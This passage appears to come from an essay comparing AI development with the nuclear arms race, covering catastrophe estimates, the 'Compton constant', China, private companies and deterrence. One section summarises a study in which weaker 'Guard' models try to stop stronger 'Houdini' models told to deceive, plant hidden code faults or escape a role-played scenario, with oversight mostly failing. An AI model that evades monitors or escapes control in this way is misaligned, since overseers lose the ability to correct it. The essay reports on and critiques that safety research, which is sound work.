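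AI experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe far more than the physicists did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at 10 to 20 per cent in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, thinks humans would probably lose control of a superintelligence, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers the danger negligible.

Weak evidence for a high estimate does not show that the risk is low, though. If 10 per cent is 100 times too high, the risk is still one in 1,000, which is over 300 times Compton's limit. Justifying a figure he would have accepted would require an argument like Bethe's about temperature, a reason why the disaster could not happen even if many of the details were wrong. No such argument exists yet for superintelligence.

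In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, four MIT researchers, including Tegmark, tried to use measurement in place of opinion (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They propose the name "Compton constant" for the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control, and they studied one way to prevent such an escape, having a weaker, trusted AI watch over a stronger one.

Researchers had language models play four games against one another. In each game one model, the "Guard", tried to stop another, the "Houdini", from getting round it. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the points system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in 11. They compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. The resulting lines show how quickly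 the Guards and the Houdinis improved as models became more capable.

The last step was a calculation. A trusted model could check one slightly stronger than itself, and the newly trusted model could then check the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time give only 51 per cent overall. For each game the researchers worked out the best number of steps when the final system was 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability:

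| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Oversight failed about 90 per cent of the time in two of the games and nearly as often in a third. The success rate in Debate looks better than it is, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

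This result does not mean there is a 90 per cent chance of losing control of a real superintelligence, because it assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested and that the games resemble real supervision. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, so the games do not show whether a system would deceive unprompted. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, and more capable models were hardly better at escaping than weaker ones. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and say that more realistic tests could eventually give an estimate of the real probability.

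The history behind the name "Compton constant" is doubtful. Engels and colleagues call the Compton story apocryphal. They give his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the usual one, and treat it as an estimate of the danger that persuaded him to support the Trinity test. Hendrycks and colleagues treat Compton's figure as the highest risk he would accept.

The idea may be most useful for showing how risk accumulates. If developers have to pass the same kind of test repeatedly, even a modest chance of failure adds up. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control each time, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven tests. With a three-in-a-million chance, that would take about 230,000 tests. The yearly risk from keeping nuclear weapons on alert adds up in the same way.

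### Is China racing?

The case for haste depends on a rival that is also racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is. They write that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not appeared so far. The United States has also loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if the two countries are racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

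The missile gap supports the suspicion that countries overestimate their rivals' progress, but the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came years earlier than expected, does not. Public behaviour is also a poor guide to a rival's progress, since Khrushchev bluffed about his missiles and the Americans hid the Manhattan Project.

A mistaken belief about China could also be harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap was. Satellite photographs settled the missile question, but photographs of data centres cannot show how good the software inside is, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Meanwhile, the belief could make itself true if China concludes that it has to race because Americans keep announcing that they are racing.

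### Private companies and public danger

Governments ran the projects in all eight cases, whereas private companies are building the most advanced AI. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Tooze (2026) argues from this difference that the AI race is not a repeat of the Manhattan Project, with its "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". He attributes the AI race to greed, risky debt and improvised finance. He also reports a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash, but that halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the American economy.

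This is a real difference, though money also played a part in the older races. In his *Financial Times* column, Tooze cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and says that contractors who received much of it worked to keep Washington alarmed. The groups that would lose by stopping have changed, and now include investors. Their losses matter little compared with a risk to everyone's life, but may matter a great deal to the people who have to decide whether to stop.

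Tooze also objects that the comparison is comforting, because people who invoke the Manhattan Project already know that humanity survived it. He notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that a threat to all of humanity arrived only with the hydrogen bomb. He is right about what the bombs could do, but Compton and Oppenheimer were already discussing a threat to everyone in 1942.

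He also reports that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about existential danger, people suspected them of wanting regulation that would protect their businesses. As with the missile gap, we can't tell from that interest alone whether the warning is true, and these companies would also be the first to suffer if governments responded by stopping them.

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power a single person can hold. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a system that might eventually harm millions of people. Unlike the harm from a launch, this harm comes later, when other people misuse the system, for example to make biological weapons or attack power grids. None of the eight cases involved giving the dangerous technology to the public, so they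 offer little evidence about this kind of harm.

Compton, who approved Fermi's reactor without asking the university's president, is a closer match for a company head. He was right about the reactor, but nobody outside the project could check.

LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. The cases support at least part of this argument. The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not restrict Strategic Air Command's flights, which ended because of decisions in Washington.

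### The dangers of holding back

Some people who worry about loss of control do not want to slow down. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete hard for a "healthy lead" so that it could later use part of that lead to take extra time over safety. He also feared that an authoritarian state that built superintelligence first might use it to stay in power indefinitely. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports his argument about the lead, since a team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution without losing the race.

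The historical cases give little support to the idea that a country with a lead will use it to reduce risk. The Manhattan Project did not use the months after the Alsos team's findings to measure how nitrogen reacts or to ask for outside review, and Kennedy's administration kept building missiles after learning that the United States was ahead. Leaders who gain a lead tend to find new reasons to hurry. Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States could use its advantage, and that an American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

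Hendrycks and his co-authors reject both racing for a monopoly and a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armies want the very abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Sakharov said much the same about American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. Hendrycks's group instead proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival project that gets dangerously far ahead, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. This would require each government to judge its rival's progress correctly, which American intelligence failed to do with the first Soviet bomb and the missile gap. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

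Fermi and Rabi proposed a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and other countries could probably have detected a test that broke it. The treaty of 1963 worked for a similar reason. An AI agreement would lack this advantage because training a system produces no such signal. Training does currently require enormous numbers of chips, which inspectors could count, but Rendall and colleagues expect counting chips to become less useful as better methods let developers use ordinary hardware.

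They are more hopeful about joint research on safety, which might succeed even if limits on AI fail, because whoever won the race would be more likely to know how to keep control of the AI. The secrecy around the R-16 shows the harm of working without such cooperation, since it kept American crews from learning the accident's lesson.
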